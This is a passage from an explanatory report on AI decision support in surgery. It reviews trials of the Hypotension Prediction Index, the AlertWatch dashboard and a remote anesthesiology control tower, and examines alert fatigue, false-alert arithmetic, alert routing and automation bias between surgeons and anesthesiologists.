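Some hospitals are connecting their operating rooms before these questions are answered. In October 2026, Abu Dhabi linked 60 operating rooms to Polyphonic, a Johnson & Johnson platform. According to Khaleej Times' *'We want to redefine surgery'* (2026), it searches surgical video for patterns linked to bleeding and other complications, and alerts surgeons in real time. The health department and the company will jointly fund a clinical trial alongside the program, so surgeons may receive the alerts before the trial can show whether patients bleed less.

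## What should the anesthesia team see, and what should pass between it and the surgeon?

The Toronto trial will cover 50 operations. Anesthesiologists have already tested decision support in trials with hundreds of patients, and in one with more than 70,000. Anesthesia suits this research because monitors record the patient's condition as numbers throughout the operation, so developers can train software on those records without anyone outlining organs by hand. The harms are also common enough to measure in a trial. In the largest trial of the Hypotension Prediction Index, 7% of patients in ordinary care had moderate or severe kidney injury, a far higher rate than that of bile duct injury in gallbladder surgery.

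### From a pressure wave to a prompt

Each heartbeat sends a wave of pressure through the arteries. A sensor picks up the wave from a thin tube in an artery or from a cuff around a finger, and the index's software measures features such as the wave's height, area and the slope of its sides. According to the review *Prediction and Prevention of Intraoperative Hypotension with the Hypotension Prediction Index*, the developers started with more than 2.6 million possible features and kept the 23 that best predicted low blood pressure. The software combines these into the index's score.

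The score estimates how likely mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat, is to fall below 65 millimeters of mercury (mmHg) for at least a minute, usually 5 to 15 minutes ahead. The developers recommend acting when the score reaches 85.

To choose a treatment, the anesthesiologist needs to know the cause of a high score. *Intraoperative hemodynamic management in abdominal aortic surgery* describes other measurements on the monitor that help to find it. If the volume of blood the heart pumps with each beat varies a lot as the patient breathes, the patient may need fluid. If resistance in the blood vessels is low, the patient may need a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the vessels. If the pressure rises slowly at the start of each beat, the heart may be pumping weakly.

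*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol based on these readings. When the score passed 80, the anesthesiologist checked the other measurements and gave the treatment a chart recommended, which was 250 ml of fluid, a small dose of the vasopressor ephedrine, or another drug. Doctors had written the chart in advance, and the software supplied only the forecast and the measurements.

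### Less low blood pressure, but no fewer complications

Trials have tested whether using the index reduces low blood pressure and whether it prevents the damage that low pressure may cause, and the results differ between the two questions.

*Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension* (Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues, 2020) compared the index plus a treatment protocol with standard care. *Hypotension Prediction Index for Prevention of Hypotension* (Maheshwari and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar combination on more patients. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* reports a pilot trial in major face, ear, nose and throat surgery. Habicher and colleagues studied lung surgery, and *Year in Review 2025* summarizes their results. The table lists these trials alongside the much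 larger one by Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues.

| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With the index | Standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wijnberge and colleagues | 60 | Median time below 65 mmHg | 8.0 minutes | 32.7 minutes |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | 214 | Average shortfall below 65 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg | 0.14 mmHg |
| Face, ear, nose and throat pilot | 75, in three groups | Median time below 65 mmHg | 7 minutes | 46 minutes |
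| Habicher and colleagues | 150 | Kidney injury | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | 917 | Moderate or severe kidney injury | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | 917 | Any complication within 30 days | 31.9% | 29.7% |
| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues | 917 | Death within 30 days | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Maheshwari's measure combines how far the pressure fell below 65 mmHg with how long it stayed there, averaged over the operation. A patient who spends 6 minutes of a 200-minute operation at 60 mmHg has an average shortfall of 0.15 mmHg. The typical patient in standard care therefore had little low pressure for the index to prevent. Patients had less low pressure when the researchers counted only the episodes in which clinicians intervened, but that comparison is weak because the researchers made it after the trial, and the anesthesiologists' decisions, rather than chance,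 determined which episodes it included.

*Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* (Felippe, Pinho and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 trials with 789 patients. Patients treated with the index spent about 16 fewer minutes with blood pressure below 65 mmHg, though the results varied widely between trials. Their risk of kidney injury was 19% lower, but the uncertainty ranged from 52% lower to 36% higher. In Habicher's study, patients treated with the index also had fewer and shorter episodes of low pressure, but no reduction in kidney injury.

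These trials usually gave one group both a forecast and a treatment protocol. Some of the benefit may have come from the protocol, which made anesthesiologists look for a cause and treat it promptly. In the face, ear, nose and throat pilot, the researchers also hid the advanced measurements from the anesthesiologists treating the standard-care group.

Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues ran the first trial large enough to seriously test whether using the index reduces complications, in 27 Spanish hospitals and one in Jordan. They found no reduction. More patients in the index group received drugs to support their circulation (89.1%, compared with 76.9% in standard care). But the trial didn't measure how long patients spent with low blood pressure, and no researcher watched whether staff followed the protocol. The index may therefore have failed to reduce low blood pressure in these hospitals,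 or reduced it without protecting the kidneys.

The trial also had less statistical power than planned. Its designers expected kidney injury in 10% of standard-care patients and hoped to halve it. At the actual rate of 7%, a trial of this size had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a halving. The result is compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase, so it rules out a very large benefit but not a modest one.

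Preventing low blood pressure may protect patients less than doctors had hoped. Patients whose pressure falls during surgery have more kidney and heart damage afterwards, but frail patients are prone to both. The American College of Cardiology's *Complications After Noncardiac Surgery Not Improved With Personalized Perioperative BP Management* (2025) reports two trials of other ways to manage blood pressure. In IMPROVE-multi, researchers at 15 German centers randomized 1,142 patients having major abdominal surgery, and those whose blood pressure was managed individually did no better. In PRETREAT, doctors adjusted treatment to each patient's risk of low pressure, which also didn't improve outcomes. An earlier trial, INPRESS, did find less organ dysfunction with individualized management, so the evidence is mixed. But if avoiding low pressure has little effect, even a perfect forecast of it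 would not help much.

Treating hypotension has its own risks. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, a trial of 99 patients, found less hypotension with the index but more time with high blood pressure, probably because anesthesiologists overtreated.

### Does the index add anything to the blood pressure?

An anesthesiologist can already see the current pressure and tell that a patient at 70 mmHg is closer to 65 than one at 90. Michard, Mulder and colleagues (2025), in *AI for the hemodynamic assessment of critically ill and surgical patients*, argue that the index mostly repeats this information. They cite *The hypotension prediction index is equally effective*, a study of 100 patients in which the index rose almost exactly as the pressure fell, with a correlation of 0.99. In the same study, an ordinary pressure threshold of 73 mmHg agreed with the index's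 alarm 97% of the time.

Other studies have compared how well the index and blood pressure alone predict hypotension. For any number of missed events a hospital will accept, the two give about the same number of false alarms.

Michard and colleagues trace the problem to how the developers chose their training data. The developers used what happened later to decide which earlier stretches of recording to include, and left out a "gray zone" of uncertain cases. This can exclude patients whose pressure was somewhat low but stable. Software trained without them has little chance to learn to tell a patient who will stay at 72 from one who is about to fall to 60, which is what an anesthesiologist would most like to know.

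The index's defenders have accepted part of this criticism. In *Clinically framed analysis of the hypotension prediction index*, Davies, Jian and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the original validation excluded the gray zone. They reanalyzed data from nine studies in a way meant to reflect real use. Several of these researchers work for Edwards Lifesciences, which developed the index. *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* also defends the index, noting that its use has generally reduced low blood pressure in randomized trials, provided that clinicians responded to enough of the alarms.

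The second defense shows that an early prompt with a treatment protocol can work, but not that the prompt has to come from AI. The trials compared the index with standard care, and a plain alarm set at 73 mmHg might have done as well. *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index* (2026) is the protocol for a Dutch randomized trial to test whether a plain alarm is not meaningfully worse than the index. A smaller trial in Taiwan, listed in FindATrial's *Comparing two methods to prevent low blood pressure during surgery*, will compare the index with a 73 mmHg alarm in about 100 patients.

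The dispute also affects what the screen should show. If the pressure has drifted to 71 and the index reads 90, an anesthesiologist may take the index as independent confirmation, when it largely restates the pressure. Displaying the index beside the current pressure, with a note on how closely they are linked, would make that mistake less likely. The anesthesiologist should also know what the software can't take into account. Michard and colleagues list bleeding and surgical manipulation among the causes of low pressure that cannot serve as inputs, and the surgeon may be able to report both before the anesthesiologist can detect them from the pressure wave.

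### A dashboard for the whole patient

An anesthesiologist has to follow about 40 streams of data, including blood pressure, according to Sachin Kheterpal of the University of Michigan in IHPI's *Decision support systems may improve quality of patient surgical care*. Kheterpal and colleagues studied AlertWatch, a dashboard that combines these streams in a picture of the patient's organs. The displayed heart and lungs move at the patient's own heart and breathing rates, and each organ changes color when its measurements leave the normal range. The software also uses laboratory results and existing illnesses, and gives text and sound alerts.

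Medical Xpress' *Intra-op decision support system improves process measures* (2018) describes a study that used the records of 26,769 patients over six years. The study had three groups: 7,954 patients whose anesthesia team used the dashboard for at least 75% of the operation, patients from the same period whose team used it less, and patients from before the dashboard was introduced.

The clearest improvement was in ventilation, where very large breaths can injure the lungs. *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* reports that 28% of patients in the dashboard group received breaths above 10 ml per kilogram of body weight, compared with 37% of patients without the dashboard. The dashboard group also received slightly less fluid. The median time at low blood pressure was one minute in both groups, which left little room for improvement. Complications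 and length of stay did not improve.

Anesthesiologists chose how much to use the dashboard, and those who kept it open may have been more careful in other ways. That could explain some of the better ventilation. This bias should, if anything, have made the dashboard look better than it was, so the lack of any effect on complications is stronger evidence that it didn't reduce them.

In an editorial published with the study, the anesthesiologist Daniel Sessler warned that such systems could easily contain a hundred or more alerts, some of them useless, and argued that hospitals should expect formal tests of them, as they do for drugs. Each alert needs its own test because some problems are simpler to correct than others. An anesthesiologist can correct an excessive breath size in seconds by changing a ventilator setting, but a fall in blood pressure may have several causes, some of them surgical.

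### Advice from a control tower

At a hospital in St. Louis, researchers moved the dashboard from the operating room to a remote center, where an anesthesiologist and a research coordinator, sometimes with other staff, watched dozens of operations at once. They saw alerts from AlertWatch and machine-learning estimates of each patient's risk of complications. They could review the anesthetic plan for a difficult case and send suggestions, or call or text the team when an alert seemed important.

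The TECTONICS trial randomly assigned operating rooms each day to receive telemedicine support for anesthesia care or not. *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care on postoperative outcomes* (King, Fritz and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 71,927 patients.

| Outcome | Remote support | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Respiratory failure | 3.2% | 3.2% |
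| Acute kidney injury | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Delirium in intensive care | 32.6% | 32.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The trial was large enough to make a substantial benefit for the average patient unlikely.

The remote team had no authority over treatment. AHRQ's *The Anesthesiology Control Tower*, a project page from a US health research agency, calls the clinicians in the operating room the "ground team" and leaves final decisions to them. The trial's *Protocol for the Effectiveness of an Anesthesiology Control Tower System* also let them take whatever action they judged appropriate. But the remote team decided which alerts to pass on and which to silence, so the ground team could not weigh alerts it never heard about.

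The tower's staff could also see alerts for patients in usual care. The researchers told them to stay silent about these unless a patient might be in imminent danger, for example because the anesthetic was not reaching the patient.

The ground team often didn't follow the advice. When the researchers checked a random sample of contacts, they judged 69% of the recommendations actionable and found that clinicians had followed 51%. In an earlier set of observations from the same project, the figure was 42%. These numbers don't show who was right. A clinician beside the patient may know that a low reading came from a surgeon leaning on the blood-pressure cuff, or may have already given the drug the tower suggested.

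The overall result is harder to interpret because tower staff delivered alerts for only 2,044 of the 35,302 patients assigned to them (5.8%), though they reviewed the plans of about a third. If each of those contacts had halved the patient's risk of kidney injury, the rate for the whole group would have fallen only from 7.1% to about 6.9%, too small a change for even this trial to detect. An exploratory analysis of the reviewed patients also found no benefit, although staff tended to choose sicker patients for review.

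The usual-care group may also have benefited. The same anesthesiologists treated both groups, and many took shifts in the tower. An anesthesiologist who received repeated messages about blood sugar would probably manage it better for every patient. A trial that compared whole hospitals could measure that effect, but it would need many hospitals.

### What each specialty needs from the other

The tower team watched the anesthesia record, but the ground team knew more about what the surgeon was doing. Even in the room, anesthesiologists often have to infer what is happening in the surgery. An anesthetist writing for BJS Academy describes colleagues who notice trouble when the surgeon goes quiet, the suction sounds different, or the surgeon's tone with the scrub nurse changes. The writer has worked with one surgeon for 18 years, and an anesthesiologist who met the surgeon that morning has much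 less to go on.

Javaheri, Ghamarnejad and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Same Space, Divergent Needs*, observed 45 open, keyhole and robotic operations and held focus groups with surgeons and anesthesiologists. Anesthesiologists had trouble interpreting the surgical field and hesitated to interrupt. Surgeons tended to assume the anesthesiologist was following the operation, and to underestimate blood loss and how long the operation would take. Each group can therefore believe the other knows something nobody has mentioned.

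| Information | Who needs it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Current and next surgical step | Anesthesiologist | Preparing for clamping, tilting or a change in gas pressure |
| Bleeding, seen or expected | Anesthesiologist | Ordering blood and giving fluid before the pressure falls |
| Time remaining | Anesthesiologist | Deciding whether to give another dose of a long-acting drug |
| Instability and its likely cause | Surgeon | Pausing, letting out gas or looking for hidden bleeding |
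| How long the patient can tolerate the current step | Surgeon | Choosing between finishing it and stopping now |

Software could pass on some of the surgical information without anyone having to speak. Step recognition, the AI function that surgeons rated lowest in the survey by Badaloni and colleagues, could let the anesthesiologist follow the operation without distracting the surgeon. Javaheri and colleagues propose a system whose functions include interpreting the surgical scene, estimating the time remaining and measuring blood loss. Their study was qualitative, so it identifies what the two specialties lack but doesn't show that such a system would help patients.

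An automatic estimate of the time left in an operation can create false confidence. If the software predicts 15 more minutes but the surgeon has just found dense scar tissue, the anesthesiologist may let the muscle relaxant wear off too early. A range of times would be safer than a single figure. The surgeon should still announce a change of plan aloud, because the software may need several minutes of video to detect it.

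Information going to the surgeon needs more filtering. Michard and colleagues estimate that one-third to two-thirds of the index's alerts are false, and the anesthesiologist can deal with many of the real ones alone. Sending the raw score to the surgeon would interrupt the dissection for problems the surgeon can't solve. A useful message gives the anesthesiologist's judgment and a request: "The pressure is dropping and drugs aren't holding it. Can you stop and check for bleeding?"

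This filter fails if the anesthesiologist stays silent. *Surgeon and Anesthesiologist Perceptions and Expectations of Each Other* (2026), based on interviews with 20 surgeons and 20 anesthesiologists, suggests why some might. Anesthesiologists described difficult surgeons as failing to recognize their expertise and putting operative goals ahead of the patient's physiology. Surgeons described difficult anesthesiologists as lacking dedication and not taking equal ownership of patients. The interviewers asked about strained relationships as well as good ones, so these complaints don't show how common strain is, but they do suggest that a warning is most likely to go unheard when the relationship is strained.

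A hospital could add an automatic notice to the surgeon's screen, so that the warning doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to interrupt. It would appear if the measured blood pressure stayed below an agreed level for a set time despite treatment. The trigger should be a measurement rather than a forecast, to limit alert fatigue. Javaheri and colleagues include a related aid for liver surgery, a timer that shows the surgeon how long a clamp has cut off the organ's blood supply.

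### When the anesthesiologist should decide

In the gallbladder example, suppose the mean pressure is 74 and the index is 83 while the surgeon is separating the duct from the artery. The anesthesiologist gives a small dose of ephedrine and does not need to ask the surgeon for anything. Seeing the surgical step on the anesthesia screen helps the anesthesiologist recognize that this would be a bad moment for an avoidable interruption.

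Five minutes later, the pressure is 52 and falling, despite more ephedrine and fluid. The index is near 100, but this adds nothing because the pressure is already below the level the index was meant to predict. The anesthesiologist asks about bleeding, and the surgeon looks and finds none. The gas in the abdomen and the head-up tilt are now the most likely causes that the team can quickly reverse. The imagined co-pilot shows the surgeon a 93% chance of a good outcome from continuing, and the surgeon wants three more minutes to finish the Critical View of Safety.

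The anesthesiologist should decide whether the surgeon gets those three minutes. The choice now depends mainly on how long the patient's heart, brain and kidneys can tolerate the low blood pressure, rather than on the anatomy, and the anesthesiologist has the measurements and training to judge this. The surgeon naturally wants to finish the step, and the co-pilot's estimate may reinforce that wish even though it doesn't account for the last five minutes of blood pressure. The anesthesiologist should be able to order the gas out and the table leveled. The surgeon then decides how to do this safely, for example by withdrawing the instruments before the view disappears.

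If the surgeon had found a bleeding vessel, letting out the gas would have taken away the view needed to stop the bleeding, and could have made some bleeding worse by removing the pressure on the veins. In that case, the surgeon should choose how to control the vessel while the anesthesiologist supports the circulation and calls for blood. The monitor shows 52 in both cases, so software could not determine from that number alone who should decide.

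Sending options to the surgeon first works badly in the first case. The surgeon would see the co-pilot's option to let out some gas and wait, but the anesthesiologist would hear of it only if the surgeon chose it. The King's College group accepts that final responsibility sometimes rests with the anesthesiologist. To follow the same rule, a co-pilot would have to send any option that depends on the patient's stability to the surgeon and the anesthesiologist at the same time, and keep it on the anesthesiologist's screen even if the surgeon chose to continue.

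## When do alerts help, and when do staff stop heeding them?

An automatic notice to the surgeon would add another signal to a room that already has about one alarm a minute. Schmid and colleagues recorded every alarm from the patient monitor and the anesthesia machine during 25 planned heart operations. They counted 8,975 alarms, an average of 359 per operation, and about 80% had no effect on treatment.

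*Patient monitor and ventilation workstation alarming patterns during cardiac surgery* (2009), a poster from the same group that apparently covers the same operations, reports 3,515 alarms that the researchers judged relevant, meaning that they called for a medical response. Physicians responded to 1,742 of them. They may have overlooked some of the others, but one fall in blood pressure can set off several alarms, and an anesthesiologist who has just given a drug may not need to do anything more when the next one sounds.

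Alarms are about as frequent in keyhole surgery. *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays* (Nensi, Palter and colleagues, 2021) analyzed recordings of 25 hysterectomies at a Canadian hospital in 2019 and 2020. The median operation lasted 165 minutes and had 158 machine alarms.

Decision support can produce far fewer alerts. In *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care*, Tremper, Mace and colleagues (2018) counted 1.7 alerts per hour of anesthesia from AlertWatch, the dashboard that the St. Louis control tower later used. A new AI tool might therefore add few signals to the total. It is harder to get staff to notice its alerts among dozens of alarms an hour that they have good reason to ignore.

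Hospitals have better records of how staff respond to pop-up drug warnings. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings in 2020. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts between 2019 and 2021, although the software classed all of them as very severe. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in England override 69% of 199 alerts.

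Doctors who override an alert may be right to do so, and may still follow its advice. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 (7.3%) of 382 drug alerts reviewed from 2019 and 2020 were clinically relevant. The researchers deliberately picked drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher. The Saudi doctors' most common reasons for overriding were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). A hospital therefore can't measure alert fatigue from override rates alone.

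### Overload or distrust

Staff may stop responding to alerts because there are too many to deal with, or because they have learned that the alerts are usually wrong. If there are too many, removing almost any of them should improve the response to the rest, but if staff distrust the alerts, a hospital has to remove the false or uninformative ones.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to 2013 for signs of both overload and distrust. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, which fits overload. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. This fits distrust, since a repeated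 reminder rarely contains anything new. Clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as the others.

Clinicians might also stop noticing an alert because it has become familiar. Ancker and colleagues did not find this effect with six newly introduced reminders, but they cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

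Studies of nurses give mixed results. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, by Paine, Goel and colleagues, found only two studies that related nurses' response times to the number of alarms. On an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds for those with the fewest, but the number of false alarms made no difference. In a children's hospital, nurses responded more slowly to patients who had recently had many alarms that needed no action. Since nearly all the alarms there needed no action, we can't tell whether nurses slowed down because they distrusted the alarms or because there were too many to handle.

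The children's hospital team's follow-up study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017), did not find the same effect. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), recent alarms that needed no action did not slow the nurses down. They took 5.5 minutes to respond if the patient had previously had an alarm that needed intervention, and 10.7 minutes otherwise. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 for those with more than two. The nurses seem to have learned which patients' alarms were worth answering, and to have answered them faster when they had time.

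Swedish data from 2023 suggest that staff also keep responding quickly to the most urgent alarms when the total number of alarms rises. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* covers 396,011 alarms in three departments. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds for urgent alarms and 132 seconds for less urgent ones. By the study's estimates, 100 more alarms an hour would add less than a second to the confirmation time for urgent alarms and about 21 seconds for less urgent ones.

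The evidence therefore supports overload more consistently than distrust as a reason staff stop heeding alerts. Distrust also has support, but it seems to be selective. Staff learn which alerts and which patients deserve a response, rather than discounting every alarm after a run of false ones. All of this evidence comes from outside the operating room. Paine and colleagues excluded operating rooms because the anesthesiologist is usually already beside the patient. A slow response there would more likely come from attention to something else than from the time it takes to reach the patient.

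### The arithmetic of false alerts

Even an accurate model can produce mostly false alerts when the event it predicts is uncommon. Suppose software checks one or more patients over 1,000 intervals, and the event occurs in 5% of them, or 50. If the software's sensitivity is 90%, it gives an alert for 45 of the 50 events. If its specificity is also 90%, it stays silent in 90% of the 950 intervals without an event and gives false alerts in the other 95. Only 45 of the 140 alerts, or 32%, are true.

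The table shows how many interruptions result, and what happens if specificity rises to 99% while sensitivity stays the same. The fractions are averages.

| | 90% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 45 | 45 |
| False alerts | 95 | 9.5 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 32% | 83% |
| Interruptions if five people receive every alert | 700, of which 475 are false | 272.5, of which 47.5 are false |
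| Interruptions if one person receives every alert | 140, of which 95 are false | 54.5, of which 9.5 are false |

Sending the alerts to one person instead of five cuts interruptions from 700 to 140 without changing the model. The better model cuts them by less if it still alerts all five people. A hospital can change the recipients in an afternoon, whereas a developer may need years to reach 99% specificity without losing sensitivity.

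Routing a tool's alerts to one person reduces the overload on the rest of the team, but it gives the recipient no less reason to distrust them. If the anesthesiologist is the recipient, 95 of the 140 alerts are still false. The recipient benefits only when the room has several tools. If each of five people had a tool with these error rates, alerting everyone would give each person 700 alerts, while routing would give each person 140.

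False alerts are harder to tolerate when the event is rarer. At an event rate of 1%, a model with 90% sensitivity and specificity would give 9 true alerts and 99 false ones per 1,000 cases. Bile duct injury is rarer than that in many hospitals, so a tool that predicted the injury itself would need very high specificity.

When an alert goes to only one person, nobody else can respond if that person misses it. If the anesthesiologist overlooks one alert in five, nobody responds to 9 of the 45 true alerts, or to the 5 events for which the model gave no alert. If all five people received every alert and each independently overlooked one in five, somebody would notice almost every true alert. But each person might assume that a colleague was dealing with it, and most of them couldn't treat the patient anyway.

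Escalation can catch most of the true alerts that the first anesthesiologist misses. If the software passed the unanswered alerts to a second anesthesiologist, that person would receive 28 of them, 9 of which were true. If the second doctor missed alerts at the same rate as the first, the two together would miss about 2 true alerts, and the total would be 168 interruptions instead of 700. This assumes that they miss alerts independently, which would not hold in a crisis that occupied both of them.

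### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Routing**, or getting information to the right person, is an old idea in medical computing. It is part of the usual standard for decision support, which *The Case for the Anesthesiologist-Informaticist* applies to anesthesia. Surgeons at Göttingen have tried routing sound through headsets. *New technical solution to minimise noise exposure for surgical staff* describes how these block background noise and give each team member selected signals from the room.

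In *Silent operating theatre optimisation system for positive impact on surgical staff-members' stress*, Meyer-Lamp, Boos and colleagues compared 16 robotic prostate operations with the headsets and 16 without. Staff reported less stress and exhaustion with the headsets but did no better on a concentration test. They knew when they were wearing headsets, and one of the researchers invented the system. The researchers didn't report whether anyone missed an alarm, which is the main risk of routing alarms.

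A hospital could also route alerts by experience and turn some off for senior doctors. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* cites a warning against this, because experts also get distracted and forget things. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that faculty in an emergency department overrode a smaller share of their alerts (55.9%) than residents did (64.2%).

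Sorting alerts by urgency gives staff a reason to treat some differently. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* describes how Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same source of drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity and 34% at the one that didn't. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and clinicians at the first may have been unable to override the most severe warnings, which would explain the 100% rate.

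The top tier of alerts has to stay small. In the AlertWatch data, only 314 of 5,970 alerts reached the level with scrolling red text, a tone and a page, and 303 of those were for a mean blood pressure that had stayed below 55 mmHg for more than ten minutes. The teaching hospital's software, by contrast, classed 38,409 alerts as "very severe", and prescribers dismissed most of them.

Delaying alarms removes those for problems that resolve on their own. *Reduction of clinically irrelevant alarms in patient monitoring by adaptive time delays* reanalyzed recordings from operations with an algorithm that set each delay according to how far the measurement had passed its limit. Irrelevant alarms fell 73.5%, from 3,515 to 931, but the algorithm missed 13 of the 645 relevant events. It wasn't used during patient care, so the study couldn't show whether staff would have responded better to the remaining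 alarms or whether the 13 misses would have caused harm.

A randomized recovery-room trial reviewed by Paine and colleagues shows the same trade-off. Lowering the oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 85% reduced alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen. A later analysis estimated that a 15-second alarm delay would have reduced alarms by a similar amount, but staff would have learned of sudden, severe drops later.

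**Bundling**, which combines several alerts in one message, has only indirect support. Ancker and colleagues' finding that acceptance falls with each extra reminder suggests that one message might do better than five. During a pilot trial with 26,254 patients, staff at the St. Louis control tower began sending a single review of a patient's risks, with recommendations, as well as separate alerts (King, Gregory and colleagues, 2023, *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*). Anesthesia teams measured blood sugar more often in patients with diabetes (68.7%, compared with 63.8% in usual care), but patients were no less likely to end the operation cold or with high blood sugar. The trial tested the whole service, so it can't show what bundling contributed. Bundling also makes little sense for urgent alerts, which shouldn't wait for others.

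The case for **silence during critical steps** rests on advice. *Patient Safety*, from the World Federation of Societies of Anaesthesiologists (WFSA), recommends a "sterile OR rule" for situations that demand undivided attention, but notes that some distractions help teamwork and awareness. Ayas (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Effects of Operating Room Distractions*, found that errors and other technical events were more likely in operations with higher rates of machine alarms. Alarms may distract surgeons, or operations in trouble may set off more alarms.

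A single quiet period would not suit the whole room, because the critical steps differ by role. The surgeon needs quiet while identifying the bile duct, but the anesthesiologist needs it most while placing the breathing tube. During the dissection, the software could hold back routine messages to the surgeon and keep sending pressure alarms to the anesthesiologist. It would still alert the surgeon to any problem that requires the surgeon to stop.

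**A second person** can filter alerts before the team sees them or check the ones the team dismissed. The control tower staff filtered them. After the hospital changed its record system, the number of alerts rose from 18,769 to 107,376, but the share of patients in the intervention group whose teams the tower contacted fell from 15.1% to 10.6%, so the tower staff took on the extra work. The tower's later trial, by King and colleagues, found no effect on patients' outcomes, and neither trial tested escalating alerts that the anesthesia team had already seen and left unanswered.

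Pharmacists at the teaching hospital reviewed alerts that prescribers had overridden. They recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, which works out to about 25 corrections per 1,000 reviews. Such a review may be worthwhile for a dangerous drug combination that a patient will take for days, but it is too slow for an operation unless the reviewer is already watching.

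**Removing useless alerts** is the remedy that addresses both overload and distrust. At the teaching hospital, one combination of blood thinners caused 49.8% of the very severe alerts, so refining a single rule might have removed nearly half of them. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians overrode a smaller share of alerts after their institution stopped irrelevant ones. A hospital has to repeat this work because broader alert definitions and more frequent data can add alerts, as they did in the sixfold rise in St. Louis.

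The alerts worth keeping are probably those that identify a specific, easily fixed lapse. *Outcomes of clinical decision support systems in real-world perioperative care* summarizes a University of Washington study of 12,000 patients whose anesthesia teams got real-time alerts from software. Gaps of more than 15 minutes between blood-pressure readings occurred 6.7 times per 1,000 operations with the software and 15.7 times without it. The number of shorter gaps did not clearly fall. An anesthesiologist who learns that the cuff has stopped taking readings can restart it in seconds and see at once that the alert was right.

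### Too little trust and too much

The same software can cause both alert fatigue and automation bias. In the worked example with 90% specificity, 32% of alerts are true. The software is silent in 860 intervals, and 855 of those (99.4%) contain no event. An anesthesiologist who learns from experience will come to doubt the alerts and trust the silence. That is a reasonable response to the odds, but it leads to missed true alerts and late recognition of the 5 events that the software failed to detect.

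*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes how researchers distinguish compliance, the tendency to act on an alert, from reliance, the tendency to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong. Alert fatigue lowers compliance. Automation bias includes complying too much with wrong advice (errors of commission) and relying too much on the absence of alerts (errors of omission).

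The usual remedies for alert fatigue and automation bias work against each other. To reduce fatigue, a hospital makes alerts rarer and more credible, but staff may then check each one less carefully. If the hospital did this by raising the alert threshold, more events will also occur without an alert. Reminding staff that the software makes mistakes is meant to reduce automation bias, but it gives a tired anesthesiologist another reason to ignore an alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to miss as few critical events as possible, and that the resulting false alarms can make people less willing to respond.

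False alarms can protect people from automation bias. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, a paper on collision warnings in cars, cites a simulator study in which people with an unreliable warning system were less affected when it missed a hazard, because they had been ignoring it. But the paper's own participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low, and other simulator studies found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. A hospital therefore can't predict from error rates alone how its staff will respond.

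A surgical team can trust one tool too little and another too much in the same operation. An anesthesiologist worn down by the predictor's false alerts may ignore a real one, while the surgeon may accept a wrong green zone because the overlay was right in the last 40 gallbladder removals. Training that urges the whole team to trust the software more might help the anesthesiologist but endanger the surgeon's patients, and training that urges more skepticism would do the reverse.

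The hospital would do better to correct each tool separately. It could give the predictor a short delay and remove its least useful alerts, and have the surgeon name the duct before the overlay comes on. Simulations could test these changes by staging a real fall in pressure after several false alerts, and a wrong green zone after many correct ones. Researchers would need to score ignored alerts and misplaced trust in the overlay separately, because a team with both problems could seem, on average, to trust the tools the right amount.

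## What happens when nurses and assistants can see the AI's output too?

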